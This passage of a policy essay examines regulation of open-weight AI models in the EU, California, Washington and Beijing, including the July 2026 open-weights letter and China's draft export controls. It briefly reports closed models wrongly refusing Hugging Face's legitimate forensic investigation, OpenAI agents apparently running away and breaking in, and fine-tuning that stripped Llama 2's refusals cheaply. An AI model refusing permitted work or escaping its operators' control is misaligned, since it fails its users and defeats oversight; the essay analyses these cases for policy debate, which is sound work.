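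By Meta's figures, training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 calculations, nearly four times the limit. The European Commission has also said that a licence with commercial restrictions doesn't count as free. On that reading, neither Llama's licence, which has a user limit, nor Kimi K3's, which has special terms for large hosting companies, would qualify.

Industrial policy was a major reason for the lenient part. France and Germany had resisted strict rules in late 2023, when each had a promising AI company. The systemic-risk rules are closer to what Seger and colleagues wanted, because they depend on how powerful a model is likely to be. But the duty to report incidents can do little about open-weight models, since developers rarely learn of incidents involving models that others have downloaded.

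California came closest to holding developers responsible for altered copies of their models. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that their models didn't enable mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. They would also have needed a way to shut a model down, though legislators limited this requirement to copies the developer controlled.

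Fine-tuning was the harder problem for open models. Under the bill, the original developer stayed responsible for an altered copy unless the person altering it had spent more than $10 million on the retraining. But Lermen and his colleagues had removed Llama 2's refusals for less than $200. Opponents, including Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said this rule would discourage anyone from publishing a large model. Supporters could reply that no downloadable model was yet known to be big enough for the bill to cover.

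Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size when a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, and he pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. He also agreed with the bill's author that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, so the veto is poor evidence that he thought the warnings were wrong. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't make them liable for what others do to their models.

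In 2024, the federal government followed the NTIA's advice and chose to monitor open models without restricting them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged them, citing rivalry with China as the motive. It said that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become the standard in business and research around the world, and it left the choice between open and closed release to developers. The plan took biological weapons seriously, but instead of restricting models, it called for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. That precaution is sensible whatever one thinks of open weights, since it also applies to someone who learned the method from a book.

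### Kimi K3 and the July letter

A year later, the most impressive open model was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that it rattled investors and led policymakers in Washington to raise the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. According to Feng, Washington was worried about how fast China was progressing as its open models spread abroad. Blumenthal and Hawley's earlier complaint about LLaMA had instead been about criminals.

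On 24 July, three days before Moonshot published the K3 weights, 25 companies and organisations issued Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter doesn't mention China or Moonshot. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that altered versions are hard to trace, but argues against prohibiting open weights. It calls for cheaper access to computing power and shared training data, and asks lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

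Nearly all the companies that signed at the start stood to gain.

| What they sell | Original signatories | How open weights help them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Nvidia, Dell | More organisations buy hardware to run models |
| Cloud services and model hosting | Microsoft, Hugging Face | Customers need somewhere to store and run models |
| Open models | Meta, Mistral, Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Reflection | Restrictions would hit their own products |
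| Software that uses models | Box, Replit, Perplexity, ServiceNow | Cheaper models and less dependence on one supplier |
| Investment | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | Start-ups can build products without training a model |
| Computer security | CrowdStrike | Models it can adapt for defence |

The Linux Foundation and Mozilla, which have promoted open software for decades, also signed. By 3 August, Microsoft's online copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 signatories, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei answered the letter separately.

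Having a stake in the outcome doesn't make an argument wrong, and Anthropic had a stake too. CrowdStrike's signature is the most informative because the company investigates attacks. Three months after signing, it documented the ARTEX campaign, which ran mostly on DeepSeek. Its signature suggests that it expected open models to help defenders enough to justify the risk, although a security company doesn't lose business when attacks increase.

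The signatories' request for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" deserves more scrutiny than it got, because for biological weapons it would mean waiting for the first attack. They don't discuss biology in the letter, and their security argument is entirely about computers.

### Whether defenders need open models

The argument is that attackers now use advanced AI, so defenders "need access to models with comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Hugging Face had faced a similar problem days earlier, when closed models misclassified its investigation of OpenAI's runaway agents as an attack and it used open models such as GLM-5.2 instead.

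The mistake happens because an investigator has to paste in the attacker's commands and ask what they do. Even a very accurate filter can't tell an investigator from an attacker without knowing who is asking.

The case supports part of the claim. Hugging Face immediately needed a model that wouldn't refuse, and only open ones were available. But it didn't need capabilities comparable to those of the best closed models. GLM-5.2 was good enough to read the evidence, even though CAISI put it about six months behind them. An older open model might have worked as well. If so, defenders could get much of this benefit even if developers held back the weights of the strongest models.

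A closed model could also have worked if its developer had already known and trusted Hugging Face. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026 that Anthropic offers Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive work. But such schemes only help companies selected before they are attacked, and small or foreign companies may never be selected.

The account also comes from a company that hosts open models and was an original signatory of the letter. Still, the basic facts are hard to dismiss, and the break-in by OpenAI's agents supports the letter's other security argument, that closed models can fail in ways outsiders don't see.

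### What Washington did

The United States hadn't banned Chinese open models by mid-October. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that it also hadn't put their developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist many had expected it to use. The American response consisted of limits on government purchases, support for American open models and technical barriers by American companies against distillation (training one model on another's answers). Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 got its strength from distillation.

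On 19 November, the Commerce Department went further and began requiring licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already providing such services must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

The rule applies to companies based in China whether or not they publish their weights. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, said Alibaba and Moonshot relied heavily on such data centres. Alibaba had released its newest flagship model without publishing its weights three days before the rule took effect. So the rule is about holding back Chinese AI, and preventing misuse of open weights can't have been its main purpose.

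It may nevertheless slow open models more than any law aimed at them. People familiar with the companies told Reuters that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, planned for November, could be delayed to the first quarter of 2027 or later, and that Moonshot's Kimi K4 might not appear until about the middle of that year. Moonshot's usual six-month gap between major releases could grow to twelve months or more if it lost all its overseas computing. These estimates are anonymous and were made when the rules had barely started, and Chinese developers are working with Huawei on replacement chips. If the estimates prove right, open models will fall further behind closed ones, and defenders will have longer to prepare for abilities they have already seen in closed models.

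### China's draft export rules

Chinese officials could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 but didn't. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reasoned in August that they must have considered the models acceptable risks. He wrote that China benefited because developers abroad were building on its technology, its start-ups were attracting money and talent, and its cheap models put pressure on expensive American ones. He thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change the policy, but doubted that fear of dissidents would, since the state already watches its internet closely.

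Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference on 17 July to "encourage open-source", according to The Wire China. Webster points out that he also called for security and controllability in the speech.

Then, on 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of exports that are banned or need a licence. The official notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), invited comments until 15 November and required exporters to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately.

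*New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the law firm Akin, describes the draft Chinese export controls. The draft would ban the export of AI technology that writes malicious code and keeps changing it to avoid detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporting AI that helps find software flaws would require a licence. So would exporting the weights, source code and architecture of a large model if it took at least 10^26 calculations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten in certain abilities. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would put it over the parameter threshold.

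For a model that needs a licence, much depends on how it reaches foreigners. China's Ministry of Commerce explained the differences between these routes to Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*.

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app or API | Not covered |
| As a light version on their own devices | Not covered |
| From the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, with near-automatic approval possible |
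| By downloading newly published weights | Licence, with near-automatic approval |
| By having it installed on other systems abroad | Licence |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Exempt |

The draft makes publishing the weights one of the easiest routes to get approved, whereas it would be the hardest if the main aim were to keep strong models from anonymous criminals. The first weeks of registration also suggest that this is not the main aim. On 22 October, a state-media account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and foreign licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

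The ban on malicious-code technology is closer to a safety rule. The ministry said it proposed the ban because non-state actors could use the technology to threaten national security and humanity as a whole (Global Times, *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). This reason is very similar to the American warnings of 2023. The draft also bans exporting methods for making pathogens more dangerous. But an export ban would not restrict hackers inside China. Vapor Panda began its ARTEX campaign the day after the ministry published the draft.

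It is also unclear whether the ban would cover a general-purpose model such as GLM-5.3, which can build exploits although it was not designed to. Akin considers the ban's scope unsettled.

### Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot

A developer that wants to keep publishing has an obvious reason to stay well clear of that ban. Ding and Anderson report that in November Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both models came out within about a month of the draft, which is very little time to rebuild the training data for a model this size. Either the companies had begun earlier or they made the change late in training, and late changes are easier to undo. None of the accounts includes an outside test of how much ability was removed or whether fine-tuning restores it.

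Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, cited the risk of harm as a reason, rather than licences. He said the cyber ability of models, and soon their biological ability, would "reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". Amodei had given the same conditional warning, but Yao works for a company that publishes its models' weights.

Z.ai acted before there was any draft, carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, accepts that the same ability is more likely to lead to misuse in an open model than in a closed one, and that developers should therefore set lower warning levels for open models. Z.ai still published GLM-5.3 with the abilities that alarmed Anthropic. The record suggests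 that these companies cared about safety as well as wanting to avoid trouble with the ministry, though their concern wasn't strong enough to stop a release.

Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of Qwen4-Max is easier to explain by commercial motives. It launched the model, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, on 16 November. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* connects the added security measures to recent incidents and says smaller versions will follow. Alibaba had also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, well before the draft, although Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, presents the closed weights as a break with earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba charges for access to Qwen4-Max, and under the draft it could sell that access abroad without an export licence.

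### Safety or strategic assets

Charles Li of TeamT5 told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly sees its models' cyber abilities as "strategic assets". The Hong Kong commentary *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (HK01) likewise describes the draft list as China protecting technologies in which it leads. The list's contents support this interpretation. It includes advanced solar cells, which nobody has warned could cause a catastrophe, and it covers AI models that are large or highly ranked, whether or not they are dangerous.

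The draft is mostly industrial policy, with a few genuine safety rules. It does not support the warnings that LLaMA or DeepSeek-R1 would bring disaster, since Beijing allowed the release of far stronger models and was still doing so in November. The conditional warnings get some support from it, because China had gained more than any other country from open release, yet its government and leading developers now accept that some abilities are too dangerous to make available to everyone.

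The Chinese law firm JT&N still described the rules as a draft on 17 November in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. If the ministry drops the near-automatic licence for open weights, or refuses a licence because a model is too good at hacking, that will be much better evidence of a safety motive than anything in the draft.
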